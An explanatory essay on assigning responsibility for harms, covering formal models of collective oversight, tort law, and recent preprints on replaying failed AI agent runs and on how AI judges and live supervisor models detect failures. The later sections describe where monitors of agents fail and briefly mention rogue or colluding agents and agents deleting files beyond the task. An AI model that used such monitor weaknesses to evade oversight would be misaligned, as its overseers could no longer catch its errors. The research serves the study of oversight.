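Using probabilities creates a different problem when both parties are stubborn. If the governor refuses every petition, the board had no window, and if the board refuses every petition, the governor had none either. Each would escape blame because of the other's bad conduct, as Fischer's two assassins would. A reviewer can avoid this by considering the board and the governor together before judging each one. Together they could have saved the prisoner, and each failed to do its part.

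*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes a similar idea called best-effort responsibility. Three agents vote on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No single vote would have decided the outcome. Each agent is still responsible because it did not cast the vote that would have given the cat the best chance of survival.

Gaps are hard to avoid if people care about both possible outcomes of a decision. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a mechanism has no gap for either outcome only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that, however events unfold, there is a moment when one agent can guarantee either outcome. (They assume that everyone knows what has happened so far.)

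Under the American procedure for launching Minuteman II missiles, which is not an elected dictatorship, the President must order the launch, and then two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the country is under attack and the President orders nothing, no one is responsible for the lack of a response, because the President could not be sure that both officers would turn their keys.

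The same trade-off applies to the tank with two keys. Giving two people a veto over shutdowns protects the plant against needless ones, but then neither person alone can be sure of preventing a rupture. An accident reviewer usually cares about only one of the two outcomes, so a full elected dictatorship isn't necessary. The case of the two factories has no gap for the dead fish, even though neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would die.

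### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov treat what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion as a goal. A mechanism has peer k-oversight if, whenever harm occurs, at least k agents each had, at some point, a strategy that would certainly have prevented it. A mechanism with no responsibility gap therefore has peer 1-oversight.

In the main example, six factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and each lake can be reached by four factories. The fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. One AI agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three. If the first agent puts one load in each lake, the second can add at most two loads to each, because only two of its factories reach any given lake. No lake gets more than three loads, so the fish survive. The second agent can protect the fish in the same way.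 If any fish die, both agents are responsible, which makes this a case of 2-oversight.

The paper's main theorem is that if some division of the decisions among any number of agents gives k-oversight, then some division among just k agents does too. An algorithm can find such a division, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the mechanism.

The proof numbers each state by roughly how many bad moves separate it from certain harm. A state where harm is inevitable gets 0, and a state where one bad move could make it inevitable gets 1. No move can lower the number by more than one, and in every state where an agent can move, at least one move doesn't lower it. Agent 1 controls every state numbered 1, agent 2 every state numbered 2, and so on up to agent k.

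If the number starts at k or higher and the harm occurs, the number must fall from k to 0 one step at a time. Each of these k drops happens in a state that a different agent controls, and that agent could have chosen a move that kept the number the same. So each of the k agents could have prevented the harm alone. Their physical windows are all open at the start and close one after another as the harm approaches.

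In the simpler tank, where every shutdown up to step 7 works, seven supervisors who each watch one step would provide 7-oversight. But if they all rely on the same broken sensor, none of them may have grounds to act. In Mohsen and Naumov's model, agents always know which state they are in, so k-oversight counts the windows in which a supervisor could physically prevent the harm, whether or not a real supervisor would know to act. A designer who wants seven independent safeguards also has to give the supervisors separate sources of information.

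Researchers also disagree about whether it is good to have several responsible agents. Mohsen and Naumov value it because 2-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight against k agents who collude. Jiang and Naumov consider it a defect, because people who know that others could step in may leave it to them. Which effect is stronger depends on how the agents react to being one of several. If one supervisor misses 10% of faults, two who work independently will both miss 1%. But if each relies on the other enough to miss 30%, still independently, both will miss 9%, which is barely better than one supervisor working alone.

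Counterfactual responsibility differs from what logicians call "seeing to" a harm. When agents take turns, an agent sees to a harm if its move removes the last possibility of a harmless outcome. At most one agent can do this, because anyone who acted earlier left a harmless outcome possible and anyone who acts later has no such possibility to remove. 2-oversight in this sense is therefore impossible.

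A smaller version of the lakes example shows that a party can have one of the two kinds of responsibility without the other. Three factories dump one load each, and two loads in any lake kill its fish. The first factory uses lake A. The second can use B or C and picks C. The third can reach only A and C, so some fish must now die. The second factory's choice removed the last chance of a harmless outcome. Yet it isn't counterfactually responsible, because even if it had used B, the third factory might have used A and killed the fish there. Neither of the other factories could have guaranteed a harmless outcome either, so no factory is responsible under the strict test.

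The second factory's move is the point of no return for the whole group if the small level is set at zero. Knowing who made that move is useful, but it doesn't show who else could have prevented the harm. If we looked only for that person in the simpler tank example, we would identify only the supervisor on duty at step 7, although the six before her could have prevented the rupture just as well.

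### The last clear chance

From 1809, English judges applied the rule of contributory negligence, under which injured people got no compensation if their own carelessness had contributed to the accident. *Davies v Mann* (1842) introduced an exception, later known as the last clear chance, which allowed compensation if the other party had been the last one able to prevent the accident.

The owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it to graze on a public highway. According to Whitney's *Davies v. Mann*, the road was about eight yards wide, and a wagon with three horses came down a slight slope at a "smartish pace" and ran the donkey over. The accident would not have happened without the owner's carelessness, but the court still held the wagon's driver liable. He had enough opportunity to avoid the danger by taking reasonable care, according to Salmond's *Law of Torts*, as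 quoted by the legal research company Alexi. He had a duty to drive at a suitable pace even if the donkey had no right to be there.

This is sensible, within limits. When a wagon approaches a donkey left in the road, the driver can respond but an owner who has gone home can't. If the owner's mistake excused the driver completely, people could drive carelessly into anything that somebody else had wrongly left on the road.

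But the exception was also all-or-nothing. A careless owner who lost a donkey worth £10 would get nothing under the old rule and the full £10 under the exception. Comparative fault allows results in between. In Britain, an Act of 1945 let judges reduce an injured person's damages by a just and equitable amount instead of rejecting the claim, and most American states later adopted some form of comparative fault. Once careless people could recover part of their loss, courts had much less need for the exception.

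Dividing the loss also lets courts take account of earlier mistakes by third parties. In an Australian case from 1961, a driver named Chapman negligently caused an accident. Dr Cherry stopped to help him and was killed by another negligent driver, Hearse. Hearse had the last chance to avoid the death, but the courts made Chapman contribute a quarter of the damages because this kind of result was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of his driving.

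In the tank example, putting all the blame on the last party able to act would ignore the technician's part in the loss. Suppose the valve is stuck. If the technician finds the fault at step 3 and reports it, the supervisor can order a shutdown with a 0.95 chance of success. If he skips the inspection, she must rely on the sensor alone. A supervisor who weighs every reading correctly then has about a 0.48 chance of ordering a shutdown at step 5 and a 0.21 chance of ordering one at step 6. Her chance of saving the tank is 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.80, or about 0.62. Skipping the inspection therefore lowers the chance of saving the tank by about 0.33, even if the supervisor makes no mistakes.

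With high readings at steps 3, 4 and 5, she had good grounds for a shutdown but didn't act on them. The technician's failure doesn't excuse hers. The rule is right on this point, because someone who has everything needed to prevent a harm can't be excused on the grounds that somebody else should have prevented it earlier. But that doesn't clear the technician of blame. If the last party always took all the blame, everyone earlier in the chain could be careless without being blamed, and the plant would depend entirely on a noisy sensor and one person's attention.

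The word "clear" in "last clear chance" also matters, because the last person in control may have had no opportunity to prevent the harm. The driver in *Davies v Mann* did have one, since he could have seen the donkey in time if he had driven at a reasonable pace.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame often goes to that person anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and introduces the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system over which that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of Elish's work by the ethnography organisation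 EPIC. This can happen intentionally or unintentionally.

The promise of a "human in the loop" makes such mistakes easier to make. According to *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, from the University of Miami School of Law, the phrase suggests that human judgement can always override the machine, but in practice control is shared in more complicated ways.

The nearest human usually has the last physical window, but her usable window may be very short or empty. Suppose an automatic controller runs the tank, and at step 7 it sounds an alarm and hands control to the supervisor. She needs one step to work out what is wrong, so her earliest shutdown comes at step 8, when it can't succeed. The log will record that she was in charge when the tank ruptured and that a shutdown at step 7 had a 0.40 chance of working, but blaming her on that basis would be a mistake. Whoever set the controller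 to hand over at step 7 had a much longer window, because an earlier handover would have given her time to act.

Before deciding on blame, a reviewer can test for a moral crumple zone by working out the operator's usable window and then looking for people who had earlier and longer ones. The test can also support blaming the operator. If the controller had handed over at step 4 while the supervisor was watching a film, the supervisor would have had a usable window and failed to use it. The human supervisor in the Tempe crash is a harder case, because she might have had a window that the design of her job made her less likely to use. Whether Elish's term applies therefore depends on the details of the case, not just on whether an operator was working with a machine.

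### When one party knows and another can act

Sometimes the person who could prevent a harm lacks the necessary information, but someone else has it. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) builds a formal definition of the duty to warn around a famous American case. In October 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff, who had lost romantic interest in him. Less than two months earlier, he had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he meant to buy a gun and murder her. The psychiatrist reported this to the campus police.

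Tarasoff's parents could have taken her away on a long holiday, but they could not keep her away forever and didn't know when she would be in danger. The university could estimate when, because it knew about Poddar's state of mind. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model, the danger comes in either October or November, and the parents can take her away in only one of those months. Only the university knows that the danger will come in October.

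On their definition, one party is to blame for not warning another if the harm occurred and the first party knew how the second could have prevented it. This means the second party had an action that would have prevented the harm in every situation the first couldn't tell apart from the real one. A holiday in October meets this condition for the university. The parents aren't to blame under the corresponding test of their own knowledge, because as far as they knew, the dangerous month might have been November.

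In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim or telling the police. The definition of the informed window uses "should have" for the same purpose.

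The formal definition doesn't require that the university could have reached the parents, or that they would have believed the warning and left. A reviewer should therefore treat warning as an action with its own window. Suppose a colleague at the plant hears the valve rattle at step 4, can't order a shutdown, and needs one step to reach the supervisor by phone. If he calls at step 4 and she acts on the warning at once, the tank has a 0.95 chance of being saved. If he calls at step 5 or 6, the chance falls to 0.80 or 0.40. Because the call takes a step, his window closes one step before hers. If he knows that she never answers the phone and he has no other way to warn her, his window is empty.

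Differences in what people know also make it harder to trace the effects of one person's choice, because a different choice would have changed what the others saw and did. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this in models where several agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation.

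In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. The victim survives. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's well-known definition of causation, the antidote caused the survival, because the test allows the poison to stay in the coffee when the antidote is removed. But without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the victim would have survived anyway. If the technician had gone home only because he saw the supervisor at her post, a reviewer who gave her credit for staying there while he was away would make the same mistake.

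Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of causation that accounts for the information on which each agent acted. They also address a problem with Chockler and Halpern's measure, under which agents can reduce their responsibility by making more mistakes. Suppose again that a shutdown needs an order and a confirmation. On that measure, a supervisor who only forgets to confirm has responsibility of degree 1 for that failure. If she neither orders nor confirms, each failure gets 1/2, because correcting only one would not have been enough. The new methods assign responsibility to the agent so that further mistakes do not reduce it.

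The definitions were tested in simulations of the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for the problems already identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The simulations can't determine which method is fairest, but they show that a reviewer's choice of definition can matter a great deal. Chance creates a further problem, because models with identical probabilities can imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run if an agent had acted differently.

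### The Accountability Horizon

Some researchers think that responsibility for what groups of humans and AI agents do can become impossible to assign. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem to this effect. They imagine dividing responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and require the division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent can have a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
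- Foreseeability bound: an agent's share can't be larger than the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes both humans and AI agents, such as a doctor who reviews an AI system's recommendations and whose decisions then influence the system. It uses a measure of each AI agent's autonomy, which multiplies how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest value among the AI agents in such loops, and let $n$ be the number of agents in the smallest loop. If

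$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

then no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

The proof concerns an outcome that only the agents in the smallest loop can affect, so by attributability only they can have shares of responsibility for it. According to the proof, none of these agents can give the outcome a probability above $1 - \Lambda$, because each has to predict others that are partly unpredictable. By the foreseeability bound, their shares then add up to at most $n(1 - \Lambda)$. When $\Lambda$ is above the threshold, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness. For example, with three agents and $\Lambda = 0.7$, each share is at most 0.3 and the total is at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

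The theorem depends heavily on combining the foreseeability bound with completeness, and these two axioms can conflict even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. If nobody else had any effect on the death, completeness requires the driver's share to be 1, but the foreseeability bound limits it to 0.01. No division satisfies both axioms, even with only one agent and no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but their argument needs the agents' probabilities to add up to at least 1. They base this requirement on a legal theory of causation, which doesn't make an unlikely outcome more foreseeable.

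The limit of $1 - \Lambda$ is also doubtful. At full autonomy, it would mean that every agent in the loop gives the outcome a probability of zero. But a trader who cannot predict what the trading agents will do next may still know that they cause a loss on one day in ten. In the paper's appendix, a step in the argument for two agents includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final limit omits it.

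Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider weaker axioms. If only a fraction $\gamma$ of the responsibility has to be assigned, the threshold rises to $1 - \gamma/n$. If it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, the impossibility disappears. They tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, but acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

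Completeness is the axiom to give up for blame. Damages have to add up to the victim's loss, but blame has no fixed total. Both factories can be fully responsible for the dead fish. If nobody had an informed window, nobody is to blame, even if the victim deserves compensation.

The theorem suggests that people who supervise AI agents they can't predict may have no informed window once the agents are running, however carefully they watch them.

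## Finding the window by re-running failed AI agents

When a software agent fails, researchers can often test whether it could still have succeeded from a given step. They restore the files and the conversation as they stood at that step, let the agent continue, and check whether it succeeds. The agent's choices are partly random, so they repeat this many times and use the share of successes to estimate the chance of success that was left at that step. This can't be done after an industrial accident, because nobody can return the plant to its state five minutes earlier to find out whether a shutdown would have worked.

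An agent of this kind is a language model working in a loop, in which it chooses an action, such as running a command or issuing a refund, reads the result, and chooses again. Replay means restoring a recorded run to an earlier state and continuing from there, with or without a changed action. An investigator could test an automated car's decision program in much the same way, by re-running it on the recorded sensor data with one detail changed, but would have to simulate other road users' reactions.

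Except for the 2025 Who&When study, all of this research comes from preprints released between August and October 2026, before peer review.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out a definition that several later studies use. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step $t$ of a failed run. Keep everything before step $t$, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. If the task would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. A run can contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest:

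$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting the mistake at step } t \text{ turns failure into success}\}$$

This doesn't show when the window closed. If an agent misreads a question at step 3 and fails to check its answer at step 9, correcting either mistake might have saved the run, so the failure was still preventable at step 9. A reviewer who wants to know when the window closed needs to find the last decisive error, which is closer to what the best-policy calculation identified for the tank.

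Zhang and colleagues built a test set, Who&When, by applying the definition to failed runs from 127 systems, each made up of several cooperating agents. Three experts read the logs and recorded which agent made the decisive error and at which step, which took each of them between 23 and 31 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The definition depends on what would have happened, but the experts did not re-run anything, so their labels are opinions about it.

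The first attempts to automate the job did badly. When GPT-4o read a whole log at once, it named the experts' agent 53.5% of the time. Its best score for naming the step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. Those figures are now out of date. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step before choosing the step to blame. With the same GPT-4o, it reports scores of 50.0% on the 126 shorter runs, which have at most ten steps, and 32.8% on the 58 longer ones. In the method's final stage, called "counterfactual verification", a model judges whether a correction would have worked, without replaying the run.

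Newer models do about as well on the shorter runs without any special method. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 named the step the experts chose in 45.2% of the shorter runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to model error, because a model that names the unchecked answer at step 9 gets no credit if the experts chose the misread question at step 3, even if correcting either would have saved the run.

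### The chance of success at each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced the experts' opinions with a measurement. Their preprint defines the prefix value of a run after $t$ steps as

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left}]$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and seen so far and $B$ is the largest number of steps it may take. At the start, $V$ is simply the agent's usual success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is 0. The drop at step $t$ is

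$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

The drops over a failed run add up to the starting value, if we count any rise as a negative drop. Dividing each drop by the starting value therefore gives that step's share of the loss.

$V$ is an actualist figure, based on the assumption that the agent will keep behaving as it usually does, whereas the tank's figures were based on the best possible policy.

The curve can explain why one run failed when others succeeded, but it can't reveal a mistake that the agent always makes. $V(h_{t-1})$ is already an average over everything the agent might do at step $t$, so the curve drops only when the agent does worse at that step than it usually does. If it makes the same mistake every time, there is no drop. A tank supervisor who always ordered the shutdown at step 8 would have a $V$ of zero from the beginning, so no step would stand out.

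Shen and colleagues use the curve to define three moments in a failed run:

- The onset is the first step with a statistically significant drop.
- The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. (This is not the decisive error of Zhang and colleagues, which is the earliest mistake worth correcting.)
- The point of no return is the first step from which $V$ stays at or below 0.15, with enough continuations to be 95% confident at each step tested.

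The point of no return is called "certified" because it must meet a confidence requirement. A step qualifies if 24 continuations from it all fail, since the upper limit on $V$ is then 0.10. Even one success raises the limit to 0.19, which is too high.

The experiment used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. In each task, an agent has to change the code so that it passes the tests. The main agent, built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, tried each task eight times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. It succeeded in 68% of attempts, solving 77 tasks every time and 28 never. Only the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times were useful, because it had a real chance of solving them but sometimes failed. Shen and colleagues obtained 47 failed runs from these tasks. A second, weaker agent, which succeeded in 34% of attempts, provided 60 more.

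To draw each curve, they ran eight continuations at regular points along the run. They then added more wherever the success rate fell sharply, up to 32 on each side of the largest drop. Curves for the main agent took an average of 331 continuations each.

In its runs, the decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success, while in the other 30 the drop was spread over many steps.

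One of the sudden failures involved a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. At step 5, the agent read the part of the code that contained the problem, and nine of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that a different part must be responsible and searched for it, and none of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The search changed nothing in the code, but the agent had settled on a wrong idea and, left to itself, never gave it up.

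### How AI judges did against the curves

Shen and colleagues asked four AI judges, all OpenAI models, to read the 47 failed runs and name the earliest mistake in each. The judges found no mistake in 26 of their 188 answers and named a step in the other 162. The agent's measured chance of success did not drop at 107 of those 162 steps, or about two-thirds. The judges named the decisive step only seven times, and they named a step after the point of no return 43 times.

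In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis. The fourth chose step 49, where the agent ran a test that passed. Judges reading a transcript commonly notice a wrong idea when it appears in writing or in the code, which may be well after the agent adopted it.

Shen and colleagues also included ten successful runs, where there were few mistakes to find, and the two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, reported a mistake in eight of them. Results were similar with the weaker agent, where the chance of success did not drop at 63% of the labelled steps and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. The problem was not limited to OpenAI's models. On a smaller set of runs, the chance of success did not drop at nine of twelve tested steps chosen by Claude Opus 5.5, or at five of ten chosen by a human annotator.

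The figure of seven in 188 probably understates the judges' accuracy, because the decisive step is itself hard to measure. In a simulation based on their own curves, Shen and colleagues found that their full procedure recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time, so even a perfect judge would get a low score. When a run fails gradually, several steps may have similar drops, and which one looks largest depends on random variation.

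"No drop" also needs to be read with caution. Most of the labelled steps had 16 continuations on each side, which is enough to detect a drop of about 0.3 in the chance of success but could easily miss one of 0.05. A step after the point of no return could also show no drop because the chance of success was already close to zero.

The result about the point of no return is firmer because it depends on a long stretch of the curve, not on a comparison between neighbouring steps. It isn't perfect, though. In four of the 47 runs, the point of no return comes before the decisive step. That can happen when the agent's chance of success was small from the start, but in one of the four it began at 0.65 and dropped by about 0.2 some 22 steps after it had supposedly fallen below 0.15 for good. Even if a few of these points are wrong, about a quarter of the judges' labels came too late to show when the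 agent lost the task.

### Changing one action

Prefix values show whether the agent would have rescued the run by carrying on as usual, but not whether a better action at that step would have rescued it. *ReplayRCA*, a preprint by Canale and Soulis (2026), tests whether a better action would have worked. Its agents handle the back office of a simulated online shop, where they read policies, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. After a failed run, another model reads the whole record and proposes a replacement for one action. The researchers restore the shop to the moment before that action, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent finish the job.

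The score compares this with a placebo, in which the agent's original action is repeated at the same step:

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{k} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{k}$$

Canale and Soulis ran $k = 5$ continuations of each kind. The placebo matters because agents often do better on a second try. When the researchers went back to a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a model unable to diagnose the failure would seem to have repaired more than a quarter of the runs.

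The experiment used 62 failures that the agents made consistently. Grok 4.7 had the best repair score of the 13 models, at +51.3 percentage points (95% interval +40 to +63). No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

A successful repair doesn't necessarily show where a mistake began, since one failure could be repaired at either of two steps, nine apart. An agent handled a complaint about late deliveries, and the checker found that its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations succeeded, against one of five for the placebo. Two other models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order, and three of five continuations succeeded, against none for the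 placebo. A third approach, changing a refund at step 42, made things worse, with none of the five continuations succeeding, against three for the placebo.

This helps in finding a window, because a reviewer wants all the steps at which something could still have been done and doesn't need to decide which of them was the "real" cause. If one new action at step 43 usually rescues the run, the physical window was still open at step 43 for anyone who could have taken that action. But a failed repair rarely shows that the window was closed, because the model may have chosen a bad action or the run may have needed two corrections.

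Scoring by repair also ranks models differently from scoring by agreement. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. That was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked only eighth at repairing the failures. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step matched the labels in 67% to 96% of cases on the test sets they examined. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

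### Explaining a failure and preventing it

The same failures also served as a test of live supervision. A second model follows each run and receives every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, just before the agent carries it out. It can let the action through or replace it, but can intervene only once. It gets no information about how the run will end, and the 62 failures are mixed with 25 runs that would succeed without intervention.

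Four models took both tests. Their repair scores on the 62 failures were:

| Model | Explaining afterwards | Supervising live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. Its problem seems to have been timing. It detected trouble reliably, intervening in all 62 failing runs and in only three of the 25 good ones. It also had the opportunity to act at the right time, because 90% of the steps it chose afterwards were ones where a live supervisor could have intervened. But it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or order, after which the agent could still make its mistake. In 40% of the runs, it used up its only intervention before the step it later chose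 as the right one.

So the physical window was the same in both tests, but the model used it less well when it didn't know the outcome. A reviewer who asks a model to find the best moment to intervene, and then blames a live supervisor for missing it, may be setting too high a standard. It is uncertain how much too high, because three of the four models showed no clear gap, all the runs came from one simulated shop, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

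### What an observer can detect, and when

An informed window requires evidence as well as time. Zhao and colleagues set out to measure how much evidence there is before, during and after a run. Their preprint compares 72 methods, from simple rules to large language models.

Before a run, an auditor can see only the agent's task and the tools it may use. The test was to find tools the task doesn't need, such as permission to delete files for an agent that only has to read them. Flagging every tool scored 0.601 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best language model scored 0.695, a modest improvement that may come partly from how the researchers built the data. In one of the six sources, the needed tool was always listed first, so a rule that looked only at the order scored a perfect 1.

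During a run, an observer has to predict failure from the steps so far. Zhao and colleagues scored prediction methods by the chance that they rate a random failing run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On coding tasks, a method that used only the run's size scored 0.794 after the first quarter of the run. On customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70, even with the complete run.

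The coding result is less useful to a supervisor than it sounds. Failed runs in that collection were shorter, and a shorter run has a shorter first quarter, so the size of that quarter indicates the length of the whole run. A supervisor watching live doesn't know when exactly a quarter of the run has passed. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that a good score at this point doesn't mean an alarm would go off at a known time.

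With the full record of a finished run, the best stable method on coding tasks scored about 0.83 at telling failures from successes. On the short Who&When runs, language models identified the same step as the experts about half the time. More evidence helps, but the cause of a failure still isn't obvious from a complete record.

These scores can't establish when a particular supervisor had grounds to act, but they suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of work. In the simulated shop, the supervisors read the text of each run and stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and at most eight of the 25 good ones. In the customer-service runs, methods that relied on a run's size and on how its steps depended on one another barely distinguished failing runs from successful ones.

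### Errors that agents correct themselves

A supervisor who sees a mistake also has to decide whether to leave it alone. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, reports on 1,403 errors by agents that browsed websites and worked with documents and spreadsheets. The agents corrected 725 of these, slightly more than half, without help.

In one run, an agent meant to enter a departure airport clicked the browser's address bar by mistake and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. The median recovery was faster, at two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although some took dozens.

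On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. Both are older models, so these rates may not apply to current agents. GPT-5 corrected 32.8% of its errors on the web tasks, but the tasks and the software around the model also differed.

An error therefore doesn't close the window, even if the agent is alone. But correcting some errors wasn't enough. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18.0% of those in which they corrected only some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. (Runs with a mixture of corrected and uncorrected errors must have had at least two errors, so they may have been harder tasks.)

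Duan and colleagues conclude that supervisors should intervene only on errors that the agent probably won't correct. They trained a method that uses the last few steps to predict which errors will go uncorrected. It identified 59% to 75% of the uncorrected errors, depending on the model. They did not test whether intervening would have helped, so it is unclear what a supervisor would gain by following the predictions.

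The harm that waiting could cause also matters, as it did for the tank. If an agent types into the wrong box, a supervisor can wait a few steps with little risk. If the agent is about to refund the wrong customer, a 55% chance that it will notice afterwards is a poor reason to let the refund through. A high rate of self-recovery justifies waiting only when the supervisor can still act later.

### Limits of replay

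Replay requires an environment that behaves the same way each time. Shen and colleagues repeated every recorded command in a fresh copy of the agent's computer and compared the results with the recording. Only 70 of 94 runs matched, mainly because some commands print values that change each time, and the researchers dropped the other 24. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by building a simulation in which only the agent's choices are random. An agent that has written to real customers or traded on a real market is much harder to replay, because the investigator can't return the people it dealt with to their earlier state.

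The results also depend on the agent and its step limit. When the main agent continued a run from the middle, it ran out of steps in 31% of its attempts. The weaker agent ran out in 58%, and in all ten runs that Shen and colleagues checked, giving it the full 100 steps again moved the decisive step later. So a finding that the agent could no longer succeed often meant only that it couldn't succeed in the steps it had left. A different model, or a new version of the same one, would have a different curve. Companies change the models they host, as Canale and Soulis point out, so an investigator who waits too long may not be able to re-run the agent that failed.

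Finally, these studies measure task failure, which is different from harm. An agent that doesn't fix a spacing bug leaves the charts as they were, and a customer who gets the right refund with an incomplete email is not much worse off. An agent can also complete its task but do damage along the way, such as deleting files it should have left alone, and counting successes would not reveal that damage. To find the window for a harm, researchers would have to count the continuations in which that harm occurs. The method would otherwise be the same, but none of these studies has counted harms this way.

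### When the agent is past saving but its supervisor isn't

The agent passed its point of no return at step 6 of the Matplotlib run, but it didn't edit any code until step 23. By step 6 it had lost only its own tendency to look in the right place. Someone who told it to go back to the part of the code it had read at step 5, or who took over the task, would probably still have had a good chance of fixing the bug.

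This holds more generally. A supervisor can always leave the agent alone, and then the chance of success is $V(h_t)$. If she can also do something else, her best chance is at least as high. Suppose that she can do nothing cleverer than stop the agent and start it afresh with the steps that are left, and call the chance that this succeeds $R(B - t)$. Then

$$\text{supervisor's best chance} \ \geq\ \max\{V(h_t),\ R(B - t)\}$$

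So for the same small level, her point of no return can't come before the agent's, and it will often come later. Shen and colleagues tested this with real restarts. They took 30 failed runs in which restarting looked better than continuing, and restarted the agent eight times for each, at step 7 on average. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing.

Restarting has its own window, because every step the agent wastes leaves fewer for the next attempt. A supervisor who restarted the Matplotlib task at step 17, where three judges placed the first mistake, would have had 83 steps left. Waiting until step 49, where the fourth judge placed it, would have left only 51. That may not have been enough, since the main agent's runs took 61 steps on average.

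Labels that come too late for the agent can therefore still come in time for the supervisor. At step 6, the supervisor saw only a harmless search and had no reason to interfere. By step 17, she could read the wrong diagnosis. If she knew the code, she might have had both a reason to act and a way to save the task, even though the agent had passed its own point of no return eleven steps earlier.

But the judges were not reliable enough for this to work in general. Shen and colleagues calculated that if a supervisor had restarted the agent at whatever step a judge named, the overall success rate would have fallen by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges would also have interrupted many runs that were going well. Restarting at the best point on the measured curve would have raised success from 44% to 57%, but finding that point takes hundreds of continuations, which a supervisor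 can't run while the agent is working.

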